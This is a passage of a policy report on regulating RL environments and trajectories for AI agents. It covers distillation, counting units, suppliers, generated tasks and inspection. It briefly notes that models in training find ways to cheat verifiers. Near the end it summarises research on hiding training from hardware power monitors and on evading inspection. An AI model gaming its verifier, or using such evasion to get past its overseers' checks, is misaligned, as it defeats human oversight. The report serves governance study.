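Uren concludes that anything short of an outright ban will have little effect. The United States briefly placed export controls on Fable and Mythos and lifted them at the end of June. He thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. A company can keep a model's trajectories secret by not selling the model, but few will do that for long.

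### What governments have done

In April the Trump administration issued a memo calling unauthorised distillation "unacceptable", though it had little existing law to enforce against the practice. Export controls cover chips and some software, but querying a model over the internet is not exporting it, the former export-control official Kevin Wolf told Fortune (2026). The administration promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, and Uren mocked the last promise as merely one to think about acting.

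The September advisory is also voluntary. The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, and share intelligence with each other. Altering answers could work even against someone the company can't identify by name, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers.

Sanctions have been slower still. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department had held off adding DeepSeek to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any of the Chinese open-weight companies over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress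 in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged lawmakers to pass it.

Over the same months, binding action focused on hardware. After the November rule on remote access to chips, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence package. All three concern chips and the equipment for making them, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

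Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The argument is more convincing for a new flagship model than for the agent training that a compute cap would miss. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that limits on remote computing would mainly hurt the large pre-training runs behind flagship releases. He expects measures against distillation to hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner, because those measures affect the post-training of intermediate releases. If he is right, restricting trajectories would target the stage where chip controls are weakest, but governments have so far left this to the companies.

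### Rebuilding a withheld environment

Even if nobody leaks or sells an environment, a competitor can build another one, so secrecy only delays competitors. Many coding environments begin as public repositories, and developers can now generate large numbers of these environments automatically. For business software, developers build working copies of products such as Slack or Excel. Environments can also be rebuilt from old trajectories, as Wu and colleagues did, and Xiaomi allegedly used Claude for the same purpose.

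The time needed to build a copy is uncertain. Barber and Denain give prices but no durations. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. If an engineer costs $25,000 a month (an invented round number), the cheaper copy would take one engineer less than a month, and the more expensive one would take a team of four about three months. Both estimates ignore the vendor's margin, so the work may take less time.

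A competitor that copies the software still needs tasks to go with it. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, so 500 tasks for the Slack copy would add between $100,000 and $1 million. Spending more may not speed up task production much. Founders told Barber and Denain that a verifier needs many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat it, and that quality control is the main bottleneck as production grows. One laboratory researcher complained that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful. A competitor might therefore copy the application in weeks but need much longer to produce tasks worth training on.

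A head start of a few months is useful to a company racing its competitors, but much less useful to a regime meant to stop anyone from building autonomous agents, because the regime would need every competent builder to hold back indefinitely.

Secrecy should last longest where an environment depends on something outsiders can't see. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks, and Salesforce knows the obscure details of its own product better than anyone who clones it. Secrecy should be shortest for a bug-fixing environment made from a public repository, because a competitor can download the same repository and start work the same day.

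## Is there a unit in which environments and trajectories could be counted?

A legal cap needs a unit that developers and inspectors would count the same way, and limiting that unit has to restrict what a developer can achieve. The obvious candidates are environments, tasks, trajectories, rollouts, tokens, price, and the time a person would need to do the work. Three hypothetical products show how much the choice of unit matters.

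One environment is a code repository with a single, very hard task. According to Barber and Denain, an especially complex software engineering task can occasionally cost $20,000, far more than a typical one. Suppose this task costs that much and would take a skilled programmer 40 hours.

Another is a copy of an office application with 500 tasks, each of which would take a clerk half an hour. The package costs $400,000 if a high-quality copy costs $300,000 and each task costs $200, which is the low end of the usual range.

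The last product is a free program that writes new command-line exercises for as long as it runs. Each exercise would take a person five minutes. The working times for all three products are invented.

| Unit | Repository | Office copy | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tasks | 1 | 500 | no limit |
| Rollouts, at 64 per task | 64 | 32,000 | no limit |
| Price | $20,000 | $400,000 | free |
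| Human time, longest task | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Human time, all tasks | 40 hours | 250 hours | no limit |

A cap on environments would count the three products equally, though the generator has the most tasks, the office copy has the highest price, and the repository has the longest single task. Ranking the products by trajectories or tokens gives much the same order as ranking them by rollouts, since every rollout produces tokens and leaves a record that a developer can store.

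### Environments and tasks

The industry doesn't agree on where one environment ends and the next begins. Barber and Denain note that some people use the word for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks. A coding environment often holds one task, because setting up a repository is easy, while a copy of Excel can hold hundreds. A developer limited to 100 environments could put thousands of repositories behind one interface and declare them as a single environment.

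A law could define what counts as a distinct environment. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats two environments as the same if their tools, the structure of their stored data, the effects of each action and the interface to the verifier all match. Only one in eight of the paper's automatically generated environments remained after duplicates were removed, with those for mathematics and coding falling from 2,048 to 256. But a small change is enough to make an environment count as new. For example, an environment whose coding tool cuts off its output after 200 characters counts as different from one whose tool doesn't.

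Even with an agreed way to count environments, a developer could stay under a cap and still train a more capable model by choosing more varied environments. In one experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and held compute constant. A model trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0% of bug-fixing tasks from repositories it had never seen, while a model trained on eight variants each of eight repositories solved 26.1%.

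A count of tasks would be ambiguous even though each task has its own instruction and verifier, because a developer can combine several tasks into one. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to build the board game Gomoku. The request has five parts, from drawing the board to programming an opponent that searches several moves ahead, and an inspector could count it as one task or as five, because each part has its own acceptance criteria.

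The generator poses the opposite problem because it may produce thousands of exercises that differ only in their file names. He and colleagues removed near-duplicates from 10,240 tasks by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. Between 5,380 and 9,820 tasks remained, depending on how much similarity they allowed. When they compared the sequence of tools in each solution, 6,120 remained. Three people then judged 500 pairs of tasks, and their agreement was substantial but far from complete. The best automatic rule matched the majority's verdict on 87% of the pairs. That is good enough for research, but a developer subject to a cap would argue for whichever rule gave the lowest count.

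### Trajectories, rollouts and tokens

A limit on trajectories would restrict how many records a developer may train a model to imitate. The developer could respond by keeping only the best records and making each one longer. In the experiments on terminal agents, about 15,000 trajectories improved a model nearly as much as 490,500 others.

Rollouts measure how often a model practises. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported in 2025 that developers ran from a few attempts per question to hundreds, with no technical limit. A cap on rollouts would therefore constrain developers, but it would mostly reduce the least valuable practice. A study by He and colleagues converted success rates into a measure of error and estimated how much of the avoidable error each kind of data removes. For an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and coding, the results imply that doubling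 the number of environments removes about 25% of the avoidable error, doubling the number of tasks about 16%, and doubling the attempts at each task about 7%. A developer short of rollouts could make fewer attempts at each task and use the rollouts this frees on a wider variety of tasks.

Tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, are the unit closest to compute, because the model performs calculations for each one. But the number of tokens per attempt changes quickly. Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, puts a typical transcript in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* at about 20,000 tokens for SWE-bench Verified, an older bug-fixing benchmark, and about 100,000 for frontier training tasks. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI that transcripts grow fivefold each year. If that continued, a fixed token limit would become stricter each year, allowing only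 a fifth as many attempts as the year before.

A token limit is also a poor guide to the result of training. He et al. trained one model twice with the same total tokens and FLOP, but divided the data differently among environments, tasks and repeated attempts. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

### Price and human time

Money is a convenient unit because auditors know how to check invoices, and dollars spent on different products can be added together. But what a developer paid may have little to do with how much it trained. SemiAnalysis reports that website copies are typically a one-time purchase, and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. A buyer can train ten models on the same copy without paying again. The price also depends on whether the deal is exclusive, and an environment that a laboratory builds for itself has no sale price.

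Automatic generation weakens a spending limit further. He et al. generated environments for about $4.10 each and tasks for about $0.18, less than a thousandth of the lowest price that Barber and Denain's interviewees usually saw. But when half the tasks were generated, each generated task was worth only about 54% of a real one. With the total number of tasks held constant, the model did at least 5% worse than with real tasks alone once generated tasks outnumbered real ones by more than about 3.4 to 1. A developer under a spending limit would therefore still need some real tasks, but could add many generated ones.

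A tool-only regime is meant to prevent systems that can carry out long projects on their own, and human time is the measure closest to that aim. For example, a law could forbid training on any task that would take a skilled person more than a day. It would affect a growing part of the market, judging by one founder who told Barber and Denain that long tasks spanning several applications were "the future direction".

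To get around such a limit, a developer could split a 40-hour project into twenty two-hour pieces, each starting from the finished state of the one before. It is unclear how well a model trained only on the pieces would manage the whole project. The limit might still slow developers down, which makes it more promising than a cap on the number of files.

But somebody would have to measure the times. Timing one attempt at every task in the office copy would take 250 hours of paid work, which is feasible. An inspector could time only a sample of the generator's tasks. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. For example, typing a thousand invoices into a spreadsheet takes days but requires little planning.

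### The same task, three different models

All these units assume that a task contributes roughly the same amount to any model that trains on it. In RL it doesn't, because a model learns from the differences between its own attempts. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives attempt i a score, called its advantage, of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

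where rᵢ is the attempt's reward. If 32 of 64 attempts pass, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one attempt passes, it has an advantage of about +7.9 and the 63 failures have about −0.13 each, so the model learns mainly from its rare success.

A model learns from a group of attempts at a task only if the group includes at least one success and one failure. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. For a weaker model that solves the task 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 6%, so the task is almost useless. A stronger model that solves it 99.9% of the time has the same 6% chance of producing a failure, so it has little left to learn from the task. These chances also depend on how many attempts the developer puts in each group. With groups of 8, the size that He and colleagues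 used, the model with the 2% pass rate would get a success in only 15% of groups.

The value of a task also changes during a single training run. One person told Barber and Denain that a good set might mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable after a while. Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might discard it and move on to harder ones.

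A model can still learn from a task it always fails. A verifier that gives partial credit can score a near miss higher than a hopeless attempt. A developer can also have a person or a stronger model solve the task, then train the weaker model to imitate the solution. But the value of the task then also depends on the design of the verifier or the quality of the teacher.

A regulator could try to weight tasks by how much a model learns from them, but it would have to test them on each developer's model and repeat the tests as training went on. Some tasks are generated during training, so the regulator couldn't test them in advance. *SPADE* (2026) describes one method that adjusts problem difficulty to the learner's current performance and another that trains the problem-writer alongside the solver. In such runs, the later tasks don't exist until the model has trained on the earlier ones.

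### Seventy-eight trajectories or two thousand environments

*LIMI* provides the most striking evidence against any cap on quantity. Xiao and colleagues collected 60 requests from working developers and researchers and added 18 based on code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students then worked with GPT-5 on each of the 78 requests until it was solved, and recorded the whole exchange. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total.

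The team fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on these records and tested it on AgencyBench, a benchmark of software and research projects. Its score rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the model instead on 10,000 coding trajectories from another source raised the score to only 47.8%, and training it on 7,610 web research trajectories alone lowered the score to 36.7%.

The benchmark has only ten tasks, though each has several parts, and some of the same researchers built it. It also closely resembles the training material. One task is the Gomoku project that the paper uses as its example of a request, and another uses DynToM, a dataset from one of the papers that the team drew on for its research requests. On seven other tests of tool use and programming, the average score rose much less, from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without access to the command-line tools, the model's average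 on those tests rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

The result is therefore weak evidence that 78 examples can make a model a good agent in general, but better evidence that they can greatly improve a capable model on a particular kind of work. Even that narrower improvement is enough to make a cap on the number of trajectories ineffective.

Larger studies from 2026 instead find that quantity helps, at least when it brings variety. He et al. found that environments mattered most in every setting they tried, followed by tasks and then repeated attempts. For *Agent-World* (2026), a team from Renmin University and ByteDance built 1,978 environments from real databases and tools, and also reported that performance rises with the number of environments.

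Both findings can be true. GLM-4.5 was already a strong model, and a few good examples may have been enough to teach it to use abilities it already had. He and colleagues mostly used RL to train models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and these models had more to learn. They claim only that the order of importance holds, and warn that the effect sizes may differ for frontier models.

Training on more environments can also make a model worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, assembled 200 environments in which the model has to work from images. With compute held constant, performance rose and fell irregularly as they added more kinds of environment, partly because training on one environment can undo what the model learned in another. Models each trained on a single environment scored 48.4 on average, while one model trained on the same environments together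 scored 43.2. A set of 30, chosen to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, could beat the full 200. A cap of 30 environments would therefore still have allowed the more effective collection.

*EnvFactory* (2026) gives a similar result for models that call software tools. Its 85 environments and 2,575 tasks produced better scores than far larger competing collections. This shows that a large collection can be worse than a small one of higher quality. It doesn't show that a small collection is best, because performance was still rising at 85 environments.

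### Adding up FLOP

FLOP can be added up, even if it is also a poor measure of risk, as critics of compute caps could argue. The two runs with equal FLOP and a 14-point gap in success support that criticism. But two runs of 10²³ FLOP total 2 × 10²³, whoever carried them out and whatever the model was learning. Regulators have to agree on how to treat calculations of different numerical precision, but they can do that with a fixed conversion, as the American export rule does. A developer could also lower a count of environments by merging two into one without changing the training, but could lower a FLOP count only by doing fewer calculations.

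He and colleagues tested whether agent training data could have a common unit. In the exchange rate that best predicted their results, one environment counted as 4.2 tasks, and an extra attempt per task counted as only 0.04 of a task. This single measure explained 83% of the variation in performance, compared with about 98% when they kept environments, tasks and attempts separate. The exchange rate also varied by type of work. If a regulator set it correctly for mathematics and coding, it would be wrong for web browsing, and developers would shift towards whatever it undervalued.

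### Tasks as a unit for reporting

As with compute, a reporting rule can use a rougher unit than a cap can. The best choice is the number of distinct tasks a model attempted during training, listed by environment.

Tasks are easier to count consistently than environments. In He and colleagues' experiments, the choice of counting rule changed the number of tasks by a factor of less than two, but removing duplicates cut the number of environments by a factor of eight. Developers that use GRPO already have most of the information needed to count tasks, since their training systems must group attempts by task to compare them.

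Counting after training also solves the problem of the endless generator. The developer would report 1 task for the repository, 500 for the office copy, and the number of exercises the generator supplied during training. A developer that trains on trajectories would report the number of tasks recorded in them, which would be 78 for *LIMI*.

That small number shows why the count needs context. For each environment, a developer could report alongside the count the number of rollouts, how many hours the longest task would take a person, and the model's pass rate before and after training. A regulator could then see that a company had moved from short bug fixes to week-long projects, or that its model had gone from failing most office tasks to passing them. These facts would help a regulator decide which models to test, though they would not establish how dangerous a model was.

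Such reports would be most accurate if the number reported carried no penalty. If developers needed a licence once they reached 10,000 tasks, they would have a reason to combine five tasks into one, and inspectors would again be arguing about where a task ends.

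## Who builds environments, and could the suppliers serve as a control point?

Chip controls work through a handful of companies. If a handful of companies also made most task environments, a government could license them and decide whom they may supply, and it might not need to count tasks. Sastry and colleagues gave training data a low rating for supply concentration, but that doesn't settle whether the supply of environments is concentrated, because environments come from a separate industry that has mostly developed since they wrote.

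### Where environments come from

Some start-ups build almost nothing but environments. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, including large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, and had raised $40 million by July, according to Dina's *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026). Its backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Plato, a smaller firm that builds simulated jobs, raised $16 million in October, as Stanciuc reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (2026).

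The largest suppliers, Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI, used to sell mainly data that hired people had labelled or written, and now sell environments too. Scale AI reports that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing these companies offer is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that Mercor had 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals each spend five to ten days building simulated firms for one recent test suite, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 days of expert work.

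Laboratories also build environments themselves, and xAI and Anthropic have advertised jobs for this work. But laboratories tend to outsource the tedious parts. SemiAnalysis notes that copying existing websites, for example, takes a lot of routine engineering, which can be slow for a laboratory to do.

Software companies are natural partners for building environments because they know their own products best. Barber and Denain list Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the shopping company Shopify and the payment company Stripe. Barber and Denain don't know the terms, but they think it likely that the software companies often help create environments or tasks. Amazon has instead sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most agents from its site, but developers can still train agents on an imitation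 of the site.

Finally, some environments are free. Prime Intellect, an AI company that runs an online hub for environments, pays people bounties to build them. Commercial vendors also contribute to open projects. The OpenEnv maintainers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describe a calendar environment built by Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a task named the exact calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

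### Nine employees and four leading laboratories

A supplier can be very small. Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024 that builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), its chief executive claims that four of the five leading closed-model laboratories in the United States are paying customers, that the company is profitable, and that its annualised revenue is in the mid-eight figures. About $50 million would be more than $5 million per employee. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures, and annualised revenue extrapolates from recent months, so it can fall quickly if one customer leaves.

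Halluminate looks for work that models do badly, then uses those failures to decide which environments to build next. In August it published a benchmark of 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, based on anonymised private-equity deals. In one task, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal's terms changed along the way, so the agent had to follow the latest instructions without altering clauses that were meant to stay the same. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% on the benchmark.

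The headcount leaves out the practising deal professionals who wrote and reviewed the tasks. A licensing authority that looked only at employees would miss most of the people who know how to make the product.

Even so, this market is far easier to enter than advanced chipmaking. Halluminate has raised $38.5 million, $30 million of it in its latest round, so it apparently won its customers with about $8.5 million of outside money and whatever it earned from sales. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would invest $165 billion in Arizona alone, and it already had decades of experience and access to ASML's machines. A new environment company needs engineers, a few experts in some line of work, and access to good models. It can rent its computers and doesn't have to build a factory.

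Staying in the market may be harder than entering it. Halluminate's chief executive describes a "Moore's law of environments", in which the complexity of his company's environments has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful for training frontier models. If he is right, environments will have to be 8 to 16 times as complex in two years. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, since it implies that customers must keep buying. It also suggests that a government could slow frontier laboratories by stopping the supply of new environments, without having to track down the old ones.

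But the old ones would still suit weaker models, so a tool-only regime would have to worry about last year's environments too.

### Signs of concentration

Some evidence suggests that a few large companies are coming to control the market. Dagher, who wants the United States to stop vendors from selling to Chinese laboratories, cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) puts Mercor's valuation in November at $20 billion. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts Surge's valuation at roughly $25 billion.

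Large companies are also buying small ones. Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $43 million in March 2026 and four months later agreed to sell itself to Mercor. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) also reports that Mercor's founder had already invested in Deeptune and that Mercor claims $2 billion in annual recurring revenue.

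However, these figures cover everything the companies sell, including written examples and expert ratings. Nobody has published market shares for environments alone. Four companies could dominate the supply of hired experts while dozens of companies compete to build environments, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* counts dozens of data vendors and says new ones appear constantly.

Fleet's valuation is also better evidence of growth than of concentration. Fleet is a two-year-old company that sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, and that its annualised revenue had risen from $1 million to more than $60 million within a year. If these figures are right, Fleet faced little barrier to growth, though it still earns only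 about 3% as much as Mercor.

A better test of a control point is whether customers can manage without a given supplier. No leading chip designer can easily leave TSMC. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of a security breach in March 2026. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer. Meta had other vendors, and Mercor kept growing without Meta.

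The breach also shows a danger in relying on large suppliers. A hacking group claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and allegedly offered it for $1 million to any number of buyers. That is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day (more than $1.5 million). Kannegieter cautions that outsiders don't know how much valuable training data the thieves got. But if a licensing scheme pushed production into a few approved companies, each would hold more data worth stealing, and a single theft could supply many buyers.

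### Regulating the buyers

Demand is more concentrated than supply, at least for the most expensive environments. Mercor has historically earned most of its revenue from developers of closed models such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. Halluminate deliberately sells to a small group of frontier labs. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

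A government could therefore regulate a few laboratories instead of dozens of vendors. A rule for buyers could also cover every environment a laboratory trains on, including those it builds, downloads or generates, which a vendor licence would miss. A vendor licence would also give laboratories another reason to bring work in-house. The regulator could find the main buyers without vendors' help, since these companies also use enormous numbers of chips. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development at about $19 billion in 2026, far more than any reported budget for environments.

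That overlap limits what the rule would add, because at the frontier it would place a second set of obligations on companies the regulator could already reach through their chips. Those obligations could still be valuable, since a compute cap doesn't restrict what the companies teach their models. But the rule would be best at finding developers that chip controls can already find.

It would miss Chinese laboratories, which an American regulator can't inspect and which are important customers for some vendors. The six largest laboratories reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, although EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers more than environments, for which there is no separate estimate. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese laboratories, based partly on documents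 and partly on an anonymous source at one of the laboratories. One of the vendors, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor intends to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

For customers such as Alibaba, it makes more sense to regulate the sellers, because American law can't dictate what Alibaba trains on but can bar Mercor from supplying it. The vendors have strong reasons to resist, because a product costs almost nothing to sell a second time. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian summary of a Forbes investigation, describes ready-made datasets that are especially profitable because vendors sell them to several buyers. ChinaTalk adds that a product loses value as models improve,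 so vendors want to sell it widely before then.

A rule for frontier laboratories would also fail to cover some domestic buyers. Nvidia paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in a single quarter for expert data to train its Nemotron models, which it releases openly, so anyone can benefit from the training without buying anything. Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary companies that use agents. A regulator could lower the rule's size threshold, but it would then have to supervise, for example, a bank that trains an agent to process invoices. No threshold based on spending would cover a developer who gets environments for almost no money.

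### How software makes an environment

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a published pipeline for producing bug-fixing tasks. It starts from code that works, so it doesn't have to wait for a user to report a bug. Applied to a date library, it would go through four steps:

1. **Installation.** An AI agent works out how to install the library and run its tests, and a person checks the result. The team did this for 128 repositories of code in the Python language. All tasks from one repository share the same installation, which saves a great deal of storage.
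2. **Sabotage.** The pipeline creates many broken versions of the library. A language model may slip an error into a function, or rewrite the function from its description and get it wrong. A simple program can also make mechanical changes, such as deleting the line that checks for leap years. Other methods undo past repairs or combine several bugs.
3. **Filtering.** The pipeline runs the library's own tests on each broken version. If a test that used to pass now fails, the pipeline keeps the bug, and the tests become the verifier. If every test still passes, the pipeline discards it, since nothing could tell a successful repair from a failed one.
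4. **Description.** A language model looks at the bug and the failing test and writes a report like one a user might send. This becomes the instruction.

About half of the candidate bugs survived the filter, which left some 50,000 tasks. Generating them cost a few cents each, or a few thousand dollars in total, not counting the time people spent checking installations. At $200 a task, the low end of the usual commercial range, the same number of tasks would cost $10 million.

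The tasks are also good enough to train on. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues described earlier, a version of this set improved a small model about three quarters as much as the best set did. A language model had written the tasks in the best set too.

If a government licensed every environment vendor and then revoked all the licences, a developer who wanted a better coding agent could still download a pipeline like this one, run it on public repositories and have thousands of tasks within days or weeks. Licensing vendors gives a government control only where developers need those vendors, and developers can produce ordinary bug-fixing tasks without them.

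The vendors rely heavily on software. Mercor's chief executive wrote in November that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS. The salary figure excludes contractors' pay, which comes to more than half a billion dollars a year at the daily rate above. Human expertise is still a major cost, but a growing part of the work is running models that competitors can also use.

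andersonbcdefg, in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, takes this further. Once models have a skill, they can produce unlimited cheap data that teaches it, so the value of an environment for that skill falls towards zero. Environments would then be valuable only at the frontier, where no model can yet do the work. This fits Halluminate's business, which depends on finding tasks that the best models fail. It is bad news for anyone who wants to hold autonomy at a fixed level, because every skill that the best available models already have becomes cheap to teach to others.

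### Is quality scarce enough to control?

*SWE-smith* used tests that programmers had already written for the code as its verifiers. Most kinds of work don't come with such tests. For a due-diligence report, somebody has to decide what a good answer contains and how to recognise a bad one that looks convincing. A model that gets only half of such work right is a poor choice to write the grading criteria by itself.

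Barber and Denain's interviewees regarded quality as the scarce input. One founder found it fairly easy to recruit experts but hard to manage them and check their work, and another said that only this difficulty kept the company from earning more. A researcher at a smaller laboratory described having to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't handing the work to a language model. Vendors have an interest in saying that their product is hard to make, but the researchers who use it agree. Dagher quotes a former Google researcher as saying that broken environments make models worse.

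Automatic generation has the same weakness, as Ivison and colleagues' audit of their own verifiers showed. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, Zhan calls even environments made by people "gameable by construction" and prefers feedback from physical experiments. He is an investor who was explaining which companies deserve backing, so he may judge the rest of the field more harshly than the evidence warrants. But if he is right, even approved vendors lack a reliable method that a government could restrict access to.

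Quality could serve as a control point if it depended on something that only a few suppliers had and others couldn't acquire, such as EUV machines in chipmaking. But good environments depend mostly on people, who can change jobs. Barber and Denain report that a domain expert who is good at instructing models may write better tasks than a machine-learning specialist, and one researcher thought that a heavy user of coding agents might judge the frontier better than an AI researcher. Many people have these skills, and they can start companies without anyone's permission.

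A supplier can also use what it learns from one customer to help the next. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those products were known to work. American laboratories can prevent this by paying for exclusivity, but ChinaTalk notes that a supplier that builds a similar environment for someone else can still avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

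China offers a partial test of how much suppliers matter. Dagher argues that Chinese laboratories buy American data because they can't easily replace it. He cites Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026 and found almost no data industry comparable to the American one. If the United States cut off sales, those laboratories would have to spend scarce compute and labour on a substitute. But in the personal notes *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 suggests that the industry is missing because researchers find outside data poor and usually prefer to build environments themselves, with internal teams at ByteDance and Alibaba to support them.

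Both accounts can be partly right, since laboratories with strong researchers can do without vendors for some purposes and still save time by buying from them. If so, a ban on sales would raise Chinese laboratories' costs and delay their progress in specialist fields, but not stop it. This may be enough for Dagher, who wants to preserve an American lead and accepts that some data will get through, but a worldwide cap on autonomy would need much more than a ban on sales.

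Good environments are therefore scarce, but this scarcity doesn't create a control point comparable to chip manufacturing. Licensing vendors could slow the training of agents for work like finance or law, where verifiers need expert judgement, but only until laboratories built their own teams or models became good enough to write the tests. It would barely slow the training of coding agents, because programmers have already written and published much of the material needed to train them.

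## Could an inspector tell which environments and trajectories a model was trained on?

Requiring vendors to hold licenses can't stop a developer from building its own environments, so someone would have to inspect developers too. Suppose a law forbade training agents on week-long office projects. An inspector could look for a copy of an environment for such projects on the developer's disks (possession), evidence that a vendor or another laboratory had delivered one (transfer), or evidence that a model had learned from one (use).

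### Looking for the files

Storing or transferring trajectories leaves almost no physical trace, because the files are small. The 78 trajectories in *LIMI* total about 3.3 million tokens, or about 13 megabytes at four characters per token. Even 15,000 trajectories of 100,000 tokens each would take up only about 6 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick and cross a one-gigabit connection in under a minute. Encryption would hide their contents. An inspector could search the developer's storage, but finding nothing there wouldn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

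Finding a copy of an environment would also prove little about whether a model was trained on it, because developers use the same environments to test models and to train them. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a public environment in which an agent diagnoses broken AI training jobs. The environment's makers offer it for both "evaluation and training", and the same grader scores its 1,200 training tasks and 236 test tasks.

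An inspector who watches a developer run an environment can't tell whether the developer is testing the model or training it with reinforcement learning, because the two look the same until the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. A developer could also run a test, store the trajectories and train on them months later. Banning possession of environments would restrict safety testers, who need realistic ones to find out how well a model acts on its own.

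### Watching the machines

Environments mostly run on ordinary processors. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the processor load or network traffic that an outsider would see from large-scale RL, but a rough estimate suggests it wouldn't stand out. A batch of 1,024 attempts, the size *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used, needs up to 1,024 containers at once. If each container took one processor core (an illustrative figure), the batch would fill eight 128-core servers. Software companies routinely start large numbers of containers to test their code.

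Network traffic is no more revealing. If the containers and the AI chips are in the same building, the agent's commands stay inside. If a vendor hosts the environment, someone monitoring the connection would see a stream of short encrypted messages, much like those from a coding agent working for a paying customer. Only the vendor's logs would identify the training run.

AI chips give a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier using these recordings could separate training, inference (running a model without changing it) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is identifiable mainly from the moment when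 the system updates the model's weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference. The most effective disguise made small updates to a few added weights between long stretches of real inference. A classifier trained without examples of this disguise detected it 48 to 88% of the time, and adding a check for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69%.

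They did not record any RL, which would be harder to recognise because much of it is inference. Developers can even run the inference and the weight updates on different machines. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL run on a model with 32 billion weights in which contributors around the world generated the rollouts and central machines did the updates. A probe on a contributor's machine would have recorded only inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that inference and training may also become harder to tell apart as they converge.

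Even a perfect classifier would show only that a model was being trained. An inspector needs either the developer's records or the finished model to find out what the model was trained on.

### Rerunning part of the training

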